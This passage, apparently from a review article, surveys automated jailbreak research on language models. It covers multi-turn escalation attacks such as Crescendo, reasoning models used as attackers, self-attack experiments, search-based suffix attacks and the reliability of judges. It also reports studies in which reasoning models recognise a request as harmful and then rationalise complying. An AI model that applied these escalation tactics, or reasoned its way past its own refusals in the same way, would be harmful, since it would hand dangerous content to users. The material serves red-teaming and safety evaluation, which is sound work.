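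An attacker learns little about what went wrong from a single score from 1 to 10. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that separately estimates whether a reply engages with the request and how specific it is. The score is the product of the two, so a reply that agrees but offers nothing useful scores close to zero. The attacker also receives ratings for relevance and completeness. With ten queries per request, this method averaged 84.4% on five open models, against 72.6% for TAP and 58.8% for PAIR. It also changes how the attack switches between approaches and restarts failed attempts, so the richer feedback may account for only part of the gain.

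### Conversations that escalate

PAIR and TAP send the target each prompt in a new conversation. Perez and colleagues had already tried longer conversations in 2022, with up to eight messages from each side. Offensive replies became more common as the adversarial conversations went on, and an early offensive reply made later ones more likely.

Human red teamers have also done well with multi-turn attacks, although these required expert labour. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people succeeded on more than 70% of requests, against defences that held automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates.

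Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, automated this kind of conversation. Their attack, Crescendo, starts with a harmless question on a related subject and escalates in small steps that build on what the target has just written. Most of the troubling text therefore comes from the target, so a filter that checks only the user's messages has little to detect.

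GPT-4 served as both attacker and judge. The attacker receives the target's latest reply, summaries of earlier replies, a success score and the result of a refusal check. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the target's history but keeps it in the attacker's. This gives the attacker an advantage only on services that let users edit or regenerate earlier turns.

GPT-4, used as the judge, sometimes identified a reply as fulfilling the harmful task but still marked it as a failure because the reply broke safety rules. Russinovich and colleagues added a second GPT-4 call to catch such reasoning, and they checked the highest-scoring results by hand.

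The test used ten conversations of up to ten rounds for each of 50 requests, or up to 100 messages per request. Against GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of conversations succeeded, and 98% of requests succeeded in at least one of the ten conversations. With the same attacker and judge, PAIR's corresponding rates were 40% and 76%.

A small test on Llama 2 shows how much the earlier turns can matter. The researchers sought a mild result, a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured the probability that the reply would open with agreement. This was 99.9% after two preparatory turns and 17.3% without the first of them. It fell below 1% when the final message named the word outright and no longer referred back to the target's own text. One example on one model is weak evidence, but it isolates the effect of the conversation, which a comparison of whole attacks cannot do.

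Later work mostly finds the same advantage for multi-turn attacks. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns and 35% with one, although five turns also give the attacker more chances. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against a model trained with circuit breakers. A range of single-turn attacks had averaged 3.8% against the same model. The researchers found that the model judges did not always apply the paper's definition of success, so they carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm them.

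The size of these figures depends heavily on the budget and the judge. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, reran Crescendo and four other conversational attacks on the same 159 requests. They first gave each attack its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges, then limited all five to ten exchanges, and finally counted a success only if three different judges agreed. For GPT-4o as the target, the success rates were:

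| Attack | Original budget and judge | Ten exchanges, original judge | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first. The smaller budget reduces Foot-in-the-Door's success only a little, but the stricter judging eliminates most of it, which suggests that its original judge was lenient.

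Zhang, Wei and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks, and the part that writes the prompts made the most difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the top two attacks under the strict rules, write each message after seeing the latest reply. The other three plan their messages in advance and revise them only when something goes wrong. This fits the idea that the target's replies help the attacker, but the five attacks also differ in their instructions, and the experiment did not test timing separately.

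### Four reasoning models against nine targets

All these methods need a program to run the search or manage the conversation. In a study published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026, Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether reasoning models could work without most of that program. They paired four attackers with nine targets on 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, poison and weapons. Each conversation opened with a neutral greeting and lasted ten turns, for a total of 25,200 replies (4 × 9 × 70 × 10). In the main experiment, the researchers put the harmful request only in the attacker's instructions and never sent it directly to the target.

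Three models judged every reply on a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The judges agreed moderately on exact scores, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a sample of 100 replies, their average scores closely matched those of the three researchers. Neither the judges nor the researchers could confirm that all the harmful content was accurate.

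A request counted toward the headline success rate of 97.14% (68 of the 70 requests) if any reply in any pairing received the top score. Each request was tried in 36 pairings of ten turns each, which gave it 360 chances to succeed. The rates for individual attackers and targets vary much more. In the table below, which shows seven of the nine targets, an attacker's rate includes success against any of the nine targets, and a target's rate includes success by any of the four attackers.

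| Model | Role | Requests reaching the top score | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 of 70 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 of 70 | 87.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 of 70 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 of 70 | 12.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 of 70 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 of 70 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 of 70 | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 of 70 | 61.43% |
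| o4-mini | Target | 24 of 70 | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 of 70 | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 of 70 | 2.86% |

Even these rates are based on the best result from many replies. Few individual replies got a top score. The share was highest for cybercrime, at 7.89%, and lowest for drugs and substance abuse, at 2.31%.

Factors other than persuasive skill also affected the attackers' rates. Qwen3 235B often disclosed its plan in its messages to the target, and sometimes confused its role and argued for safety. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop after a success, sometimes with a refusal of its own. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, so its average harm score was the highest of the four even though DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on more requests.

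Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they put each request directly to the targets. The average harm score stayed below 0.6 for every target, and DeepSeek-V3, which received the top score of 5 most often, did so on only about 4% of requests. This suggests the targets would mostly have refused a plain request. But the attack uses ten messages and a direct request uses one, so this control does not separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of extra chances.

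In the second control, the researchers replaced the reasoning attacker with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, and kept the instructions the same. On a random subset of requests, 4 of 900 replies reached the top score, and the average harm score was 0.885, compared with 1.845 for DeepSeek-R1 in the main experiment. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to high success rates.

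That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The control was a single non-reasoning model, and the reasoning model Qwen3 235B averaged only 0.55 in the main experiment, below that control. GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, had also worked well as the attacker in Crescendo, though with much more software around it. It seems safer to conclude only that some reasoning models can do with written instructions alone what older attackers did with the help of a search program.

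Hagendorff and colleagues had refined those instructions through extensive testing, and the attacker did not appear to succeed when they gave it only a brief order to jailbreak the target. In a smaller test, adding a fixed safety instruction to every incoming message greatly weakened the attack.

Hagendorff and colleagues did not run PAIR, TAP, Crescendo or any other earlier attack on the same requests and targets. They call their contribution "conceptual rather than comparative" and advise against comparing their success rate with those in other papers. Their results show that the method works on many models from 2024 and 2025, but leave open whether it works better than earlier attacks.

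### Missing filters and ageing targets

Few of these experiments include the filters that surround deployed models, and those that do show different effects. When Russinovich and colleagues attacked the public Gemini service by hand, in two cases the model complied but its reply triggered an output filter. Mehrotra and colleagues placed Llama Guard between the target and the attacker to block unsafe replies. TAP's success rate fell only from 90% to 84% on GPT-4 and did not fall on GPT-4o, though the average number of queries for GPT-4o rose from 16 to 50. Llama Guard was one small open classifier, so these results are weak evidence about the filters that large developers now use.

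Researchers often cannot tell which safeguard stopped an attack on a commercial model. Zhang, Wei and colleagues caution that their results for closed models may reflect safeguards in the service as well as the model's training. A low attack success rate on a closed model is therefore weak evidence about the model itself, though it can still be good news for the provider.

Target models also become outdated quickly. Under the strict rules of *MT-JailBench*, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of requests against GPT-4o and 18.3% against GPT-5. Hagendorff and colleagues cite the safety documentation for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but tested older models from the same companies. Tan, Hsu and colleagues reran the older methods on newer models with ten queries per request. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests and TAP on 15%. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, PAIR succeeded on 22%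 and TAP on 62%.

Attacker models also become outdated, which makes such reruns hard to interpret. Tan, Hsu and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, the attacker from the PAIR paper, against targets that are years newer. Panfilov and colleagues found that success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. PAIR's 2% success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5 may therefore reflect Mixtral's limits as much as the target's robustness, and a current model running the same loop could do considerably better.

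## Experiments in which a model is used against itself

In a self-attack, a model may refuse a harmful request yet help someone get the answer from a copy of itself, which is puzzling at first.

A model may be able to jailbreak a copy of itself partly because the two copies share their weights but not their context. The attacker's context includes the purpose of the exchange, while the target receives only the messages. This explains why the target might comply, but not why the attacker would help, since its own refusal training should apply to an openly harmful task.

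In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) used models with refusal training to attack copies of themselves, and this worked better with newer models. Scale AI, the company behind the study, points out that an adversary only has to overcome the safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks, not those for every kind of harm. Those safeguards may be weaker because an attack prompt usually contains no dangerous information, and red teaming is legitimate work that developers may want their models to support. Refusal training also probably uses mostly direct requests for harmful content.

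That explanation is plausible, but a direct test would need to compare how often the same model refuses each kind of request. A model's willingness to attack can also change between versions. Scale AI's summary of *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* reports that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly resisted attacking other models, while the October version was willing.

### Attackers that refuse or give up

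Other researchers have found that many models are quite strict about refusing this kind of help. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The researchers trained a Llama model to write them instead, but it too sometimes refused or drifted from its goal during longer conversations.

Most of the instruction-tuned models tested for *ATTCK-R* (2026) also refused to act as the attacker. Llama-3.3-70B failed in two ways. Sometimes it declined outright, at the start or partway through, which stopped the program. At other times it filled in the required fields correctly but never wrote a real attack, so the attacker and target had long conversations without a jailbreak attempt. Rewriting the instructions reduced this second problem, but not enough, and *ATTCK-R* ultimately used only attackers from the Qwen3 family.

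These failures can make the target look more robust than it is if a study counts a conversation without a real attack as a failed attack. In a self-attack, strict refusal training can lower the success rate in two ways, because the model may refuse to write the attack or refuse to answer it. Most attackers in published experiments are ones that cooperated, so the results are weak evidence of how willing models are in general. Hagendorff and colleagues found that even cooperative attackers may withdraw after a success or reveal their plans to the target.

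### Reasoning models that override their own refusals

"Self-jailbreaking" has two meanings. *Reasoning-Augmented Conversation for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for an attack in which a model is used against itself. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, use it for a failure without an attacker, in which a user makes a plainly harmful request and the model recognises the harm but reasons its way to answering.

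Yong and Bach found this in models that had been trained further on reasoning, mostly in mathematics or code, which isn't meant to weaken refusals. They tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Phi, on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%.

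In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the reasoning contained at least one sentence that rationalised compliance, for example by attributing to the user a harmless purpose that the request never mentioned. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to identify these sentences and checked its labels against 250 chains of reasoning that they had labelled by hand. Of the chains that GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained a rationalisation, and it found 93.0% of all the chains that contained one.

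GPT-5 also scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any score above 1 as harmful. A mostly unhelpful reply with one useful detail can score 2, so the 60% to 95% includes some mild failures. But the researchers used the same threshold for the models before reasoning training, so it can't explain the whole increase.

The models did not simply copy these rationalisations from their training data. The s1.1 models, for instance, learned from only 1,000 examples of science problems and puzzles, and Yong and Bach found none of the common rationalising phrases in those examples.

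The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, they correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in their reasoning. When the researchers asked directly whether each request was safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

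### What changes inside the model

Yong and Bach examined the activations of s1.1-7B, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token, to find out why a model would comply with a request it identifies as harmful. They compared activations under opposite instructions and found one direction associated with complying and another with judging a request to be harmful. They then measured how far the activations pointed in each direction.

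For a single layer, with activations h and direction v, the score is essentially

score = (h · v) / ‖v‖.

As a toy example, let v be (3, 4), which has length 5. If a sentence moves the activations from (2, 1) to (1, −1), the score falls from 2 to −0.2. If v were the harmfulness direction, this would mean the sentence made the request register as less harmful.

At the last token of harmful requests, before the model had written any reasoning, s1.1-7B had a strongly positive compliance score, while the Qwen model it was trained from had a strongly negative one. Reasoning training had therefore already made the model more inclined to comply, and its rationalisations added to that inclination.

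A second experiment isolated the effect of the rationalisations. Yong and Bach took 102 cases they had labelled by hand, paused the model at a rationalising sentence and made it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as a rationalisation. They kept everything before that sentence the same. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacements lowered compliance by 0.2 and raised harmfulness by 0.1.

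The researchers also pushed the activations towards "harmful" just after a rationalisation. The model then refused more often, and stronger pushes produced more refusals. This shows that the harmfulness direction affects refusal. It is weaker evidence that the rationalisation caused the original answer, since a strong enough push might make a model refuse almost anything.

### Fifty examples as a remedy

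As a remedy, Yong and Bach propose including some safety reasoning in the training data. They retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, using s1.1-7B's usual 1,000 examples plus 50 examples of reasoning about a request in light of a safety policy. The new model kept its performance on science and mathematics tests. They did the same with a Llama model. The table shows the attack success rates, although StrongREJECT's plain requests involve no attack in the usual sense. The WildJailbreak test set draws on thousands of jailbreak tactics.

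| Test set | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama reasoning model | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The remedy works very well on plain requests and less well on deliberate jailbreaks. More examples of the same kind may not help much, since a Llama model trained with a published method that used all 1,000 examples in the safety dataset still failed on 21.4% of WildJailbreak requests. Yong and Bach suggest that the safety examples need to include attacks as well as plain requests.

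About 37% of the retrained Qwen model's safe answers still followed reasoning that contained at least one rationalising sentence, but the model was now less compliant overall and refused anyway. A rationalisation is therefore not enough to produce a harmful answer. It isn't necessary either, because 40% to 80% of the original harmful answers came without one. Many of those answers may have a simpler explanation, since *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of labelled reasoning from open models, notes that many of these models are not fully safety-trained and comply with harmful requests without any jailbreak.

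### A broader definition and a higher rate

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described a similar failure in the same month and found it more common. Nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed came after the model had recognised the harm in its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%.

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from their definitions. Mao and colleagues include cases where the model decides that adding a warning makes an answer acceptable, and these made up more than 55% of cases in all five models they classified. Reinterpreting the user's intent as harmless, which is closer to what Yong and Bach describe, accounted for 37% to 41%. For DeepSeek-R1, that is about 38% of all unsafe answers (0.937 × 0.409), within the 20% to 60% range that Yong and Bach report. The two studies may therefore agree more closely than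 their headline figures suggest. But Mao and colleagues drew their 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak, so their figures do not measure what happens without an attack.

The researchers correct the reasoning where it goes wrong. The model either rewrites the faulty steps or adds a check after them, and the researchers then train it on the corrected version. With rewriting, average attack success on Qwen3-32B fell from 39.8% to 6.1% over five safety tests, while its average score on four reasoning tests fell only from 85.8 to 84.9. On attack prompts produced by PAIR, success fell from 80.4% to 17.1%.

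### Is a model especially good at attacking itself?

People often run together three claims about models and their own safeguards:

| Claim | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| A model can write attacks that work | Strong, from many experiments that pair an attacker with a target |
| A model can override its own refusal while reasoning | Good for open reasoning models, though the size of the effect is uncertain |
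| A model is better at attacking itself than at attacking comparable models | Little, and none from a properly controlled test |

The third claim has some intuitive appeal but has not been tested directly. *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (2023) used one model in both roles partly on the assumption that a model understands its own safety training better than that of other models, which the experiment did not establish. A model can't read its own weights, and it may know little about how its developer trained it to refuse. A copy of the target might still have an advantage if it tends to write text that the target handles predictably. The closest test is in *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), where material written by the target generally worked better than material from other models, but careful selection could close the gap.

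A high self-attack rate can't settle the question, because the model may just be a strong attacker or a weak target. Kritz and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate may reflect either robust safeguards or an incapable attacker. They also found that self-attacks worked better with newer models, but those models may simply be better at attacking any target.

The basic control is to run the same attacker against itself and against other, equally capable models. Those models should also be about equally hard to jailbreak, because models with similar general ability can have very different safety training. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak attacks, found that prompts from several methods, including PAIR, succeeded more often on other models than on the model used to build them. A self-attack could therefore look weak only because the other targets were easier to jailbreak.

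If equally difficult targets are hard to find, researchers can correct for difficulty by testing two models in both roles. Suppose models A and B produce these success rates:

| Attacker | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 55% | 45% |

Model A succeeds more often against itself than against B, which looks like a self-attack advantage. But B also does ten points better against A than against itself, so A is simply the easier target. The average advantage, in percentage points, is

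advantage = [(A on A + B on B) − (A on B + B on A)] / 2.

The advantage here is (105 − 105) / 2, or zero. If A had succeeded against itself 70% of the time and the other figures had stayed the same, the advantage would have been five points. A real experiment would need many models, and the same instructions, judge and number of tries for each pairing. It should also pair each model with closely related ones, since a model might do just as well against another from the same developer as against itself.

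Such an experiment would have to count attacker refusals separately or remove them, because they could hide a real advantage. Panfilov and colleagues come closest to this design, with more than 600 pairings of attacker and target and attackers whose refusal training had been removed. But their analysis relates success to the capability gap, so it doesn't distinguish a copy of the target from any other equally capable model. The success rate their curve predicts at a gap of zero could serve as a baseline, and if self-pairings consistently beat it, that would indicate a self-attack advantage.

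## Comparisons of both kinds of attack on one scale

Published success rates cannot show whether model-written attacks are stronger than attacks found by search, because each paper chooses its own targets, requests, number of tries and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparisons of attacks often make a mistake similar to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate.

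### What has to be equal

A fair comparison needs to give both kinds of attack equal access to the target model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is at a disadvantage on closed models because it has to use suffixes built on some other model, whereas on open models it can build them on the target itself.

Changing the number of tries each attack gets can reverse their ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewords the request with a fixed fictional template, both on Vicuna-7B. Rewording succeeded 64% of the time and the template 32%, but rewording could draw up to 25 replies per request and the template only one. With at most five replies each, the template succeeded 66% of the time and rewording 16%. This change also cut the rewording attack from five separate starting points to one, so the number of replies may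 explain only part of the reversal.

Counting tries also leaves out most of the work in a gradient search. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a measure that discounts each success according to the number of steps it took. Under this measure, GCG's score fell by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points across three model families, and PAIR's fell by more. The score of PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts), in which an attacker model rewrites the request once using a persuasion technique, did not fall. These discounts depend on a penalty the researchers chose, and a step of PAIR involves different work from a step of GCG.

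Attacks also differ in how natural their text looks. A comparison that ignores this favours token search, because a simple filter can often catch its output. Finally, the same judge has to score every attack, and it has to be about equally accurate on the replies each attack produces.

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to standardise parts of these comparisons. They counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers. In studies that looked for refusal phrases, changing how many tokens the target could write moved the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes this number at 512 and uses the same requests and judge for every attack.

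The researchers ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked well on all of them. GCG was the most effective on robust models such as Llama 2. It succeeded about 32% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version, but each test case took 20 minutes on a specialised processor. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers still use the study's requests and judge.

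### Both kinds of attack under common limits

HarmBench did not limit compute or require natural text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) set a minimum for how natural the text had to be and counted the compute each attack used.

To measure naturalness, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The counts give the probability of each token after the one before it. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs with probabilities p₁ to p₇, the score is

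perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7).

If each of the seven pairs has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If one of them has a probability of 1 in 100 million instead, the perplexity rises to about 720. A table of counts gives the same score whichever model is under attack, whereas a score from a language model would depend on which model computed it.

An attack had to keep every window's score below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. The limit is lenient, because even if all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely to come next, every text would score only 32,000. A prompt can therefore look very odd to a human reader and still pass.

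Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used 300 HarmBench requests, one message per attempt, the HarmBench judge and the same safety instructions for every target. They also adapted each attack to search only among prompts that met the limit. A fair test required this, because the limit blocked nearly all the prompts from the unadapted versions of GCG and PRS, the two strongest attacks.

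| Attack | How it produces the text | Average success without the limit | Average success within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search for a suffix, inside a written template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient search for a suffix | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search over readable text, with help from a language model | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
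| BEAST | Search for a fluent suffix | 10% | 10% |

PRS came first on all ten models, and GCG beat PAIR on nine of them within the limit. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that search significantly outperforms recent model-written attacks, which holds for PRS and GCG but not for BEAST, a search attack that came last.

PRS also relies on human work, because it places the request and suffix inside a template that someone wrote beforehand. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reran this kind of attack with templates customised for each model. Before any search, the starting prompts succeeded 8% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 54% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo. After the search, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 100%. The search therefore accounted for most of the successes on the Llama model, but less than half of those on GPT-4 Turbo.

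The attacks also used unequal amounts of compute. Boreiko and colleagues counted floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, but let each attack keep its own stopping rule, so a low-compute attack that stopped early might have done better with more time. In their smaller test on Llama-2-7B, the naturalness limit cut PRS's success rate from 90% to 62% and raised its median compute by about half.

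### The capability gap between attacker and target

PAIR's 13% also depends on the ability of Mixtral 8x7B, the only attacker model that Boreiko and colleagues used with it. Panfilov and colleagues measured how much the choice of attacker model matters. They tested only model-written attacks (PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo), so their results do not directly rank the two kinds of attack, but they help explain why the ranking might change.

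The researchers paired 22 open attacker models without refusal training with 29 targets, making more than 600 pairings. More than 150 of these were against closed reasoning models. For each pairing, they used the first 50 HarmBench requests, allowed up to 25 tries at each, and kept the result of whichever attack did best.

They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Targets with higher scores were harder to jailbreak, and the success rate fell fastest once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

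To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues converted each score to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, and higher scores have positive logits. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The researchers fitted a line for each target and took the median across targets:

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

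If the attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and logit(ASR) is −0.79. The success rate is then 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%.

If the attacker scores 0.62, about the level of the strongest attacker in the study, and the target scores 0.85, their logits are 0.49 and 1.73. The gap is about −1.25, so logit(ASR) is about −2.94 and the predicted success rate is 5%. If the two models swap roles, the predicted rate is about 80%.

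The ranking in the earlier comparison might therefore change. Against a target that scores 0.62, replacing an attacker that also scores 0.62 with one that scores 0.85 should raise the success rate from 31% to 80% with the same method. Token search does not benefit this way from better attacker models, except where a model helps to design the search.

### How far to trust the curve

The curve predicts the best of four attacks with 25 tries each, so a single attack would usually do worse. With 50 requests, a 5% success rate is only two or three successes, so small predicted rates are hard to check.

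Panfilov and colleagues tested the approach on held-out targets by fitting a curve only to Qwen2.5 models, and it closely matched the results for closed reasoning models. All of these closed models scored higher than every attacker, so the test covers only negative gaps.

The three Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B did not fit the pattern. They resisted even much more capable attackers, and the researchers left them out of the median line. The researchers suspect that Llama 2 refuses too readily in general and that Llama-3-8B was trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Safety training can evidently help a model resist a stronger attacker, though the model becomes less useful if it also refuses harmless requests.

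Three of these outliers were among the ten targets in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues, which may have disadvantaged PAIR. However, they do not account for the difference between PAIR and PRS, because leaving them out raises PAIR's average within the limit from 13% to 18% and also raises PRS's from 82% to 85%.

Panfilov and colleagues warn that specially trained attackers may also not fit the curve. If training can turn a weak model into a strong attacker, its exam score will understate the danger. They add that attackers trained against one target have often done poorly against newer targets.

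The exam becomes less useful as scores approach 100%. Raising a score from 90% to 95% adds about as much to the logit as raising it from 50% to 68%, so a few errors in the answer key could noticeably change the gap between two very capable models.

The researchers forecast that human red teamers will lose effectiveness. They represent a person by an exam score of 0.898, and the curve predicts about 11% success against a target at 0.95. But people can reuse a trick they discover on one request for all the others, whereas these attacks started afresh for each request. An exam score may also be a poor measure of a person's skill at persuasion. Among the attacker models, success correlated more strongly with scores in social sciences such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering, though the correlations were high for nearly every subject.

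Mazeika and colleagues found no link between a target's size and its robustness within a model family. This finding does not necessarily conflict with the curve, which uses exam scores instead of size and covers much more capable models. If the attackers in 2024 were already more capable than most targets, small differences between targets might not have mattered much.

The four attacks also scaled differently. TAP had the highest success rates across the larger gaps, and both TAP and PAIR beat Crescendo overall when given the same number of queries. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's strong original results to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. On the more robust targets, however, Crescendo and PAP did better than TAP and PAIR.

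### Scoring what the attacker gets

All these success rates depend on what counts as a success. HarmBench counts any clear attempt to fulfil the request, even if the answer contains mistakes, to separate a model's safeguards from its ability. An answer counted as a success may therefore not be useful to an attacker.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to measure usefulness. Their method has a language model decide whether the reply is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

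score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A vague reply that agrees to help may score 0.1, while a refusal always scores zero.

Five people rated 1,361 replies, and the researchers compared their median ratings with scores from nine automatic judges. The judge that looked for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge that used PAIR's scoring instructions overrated them by 0.15, so an attack whose results were scored with those instructions would look stronger than it was. The HarmBench judge and the main StrongREJECT judge were each off by about 0.01.

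The judges overrated some attacks more than others, so their rankings of the attacks also differed from the human ranking. For attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ranking by refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, which means it tended to reverse the order. The correlation was 0.25 for PAIR's instructions, 0.82 for HarmBench and 0.90 for the better of two StrongREJECT versions.

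Souly and colleagues scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B. The two most effective were PAIR and PAP, which both use a language model to write the attack. GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the other two models. This seems to contradict the ranking by Boreiko and colleagues, but GCG could not use the gradients of the GPT models, which are closed. Souly and colleagues also suggest that developers may have trained newer models against such suffixes.

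Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge alone can change the ranking of attacks. They ran eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests per model, and scored the replies in three ways. The table gives averages over the three models for two model-written attacks and two search-based attacks.

| Attack | Final replies considered per request | No refusal phrase | Fine-tuned classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
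|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 3 | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| PAP | 5 | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| GCG | 1 | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63% | 7% | 37% |

PAIR beats GCG by 25 percentage points when any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a success, but trails it by 6 points when replies are scored with the StrongREJECT instructions. PAP ranks last of the four attacks on one measure and first on another. Its 53% result calls for particular caution because the same model, Qwen3-30B, wrote its prompts and scored the replies. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment, so the 6-point difference may be due to chance.

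The largest discrepancy came from an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96% of the time under the refusal-phrase rule and 2.7% of the time under the StrongREJECT instructions. For Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

### When the judge is wrong

An automatic judge can count failed attacks as successes and miss attacks that succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 596 replies. A specialised classifier found 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, though most of their flags were correct.

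If people considered 240 of 600 replies harmful, the classifier would flag about 280 at Gao's rates, while the chat model that missed the most harmful replies would flag fewer than 20. Two papers could therefore report success rates of 47% and 3% for the same replies.

Attacks can make judging harder by changing the style of the replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models and found that the average judge did only slightly better than chance. Boreiko and colleagues had found the HarmBench judge 92% accurate on 2,000 replies they labelled by hand. The two results may not conflict, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

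False alarms inflated Best-of-N's success rate disproportionately because it tries so many versions of each request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If an attack's reported rate is 80% and half the flags are correct, the corrected rate is 40%. This correction is rough because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, and because it doesn't account for a request with ten flagged replies being more likely to be a real success than a request with one.

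Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the judge inside the loop. The choice of judge hardly affected ASR@25, but better judges raised ASR@1, the success rate when only the top-ranked prompt counts.

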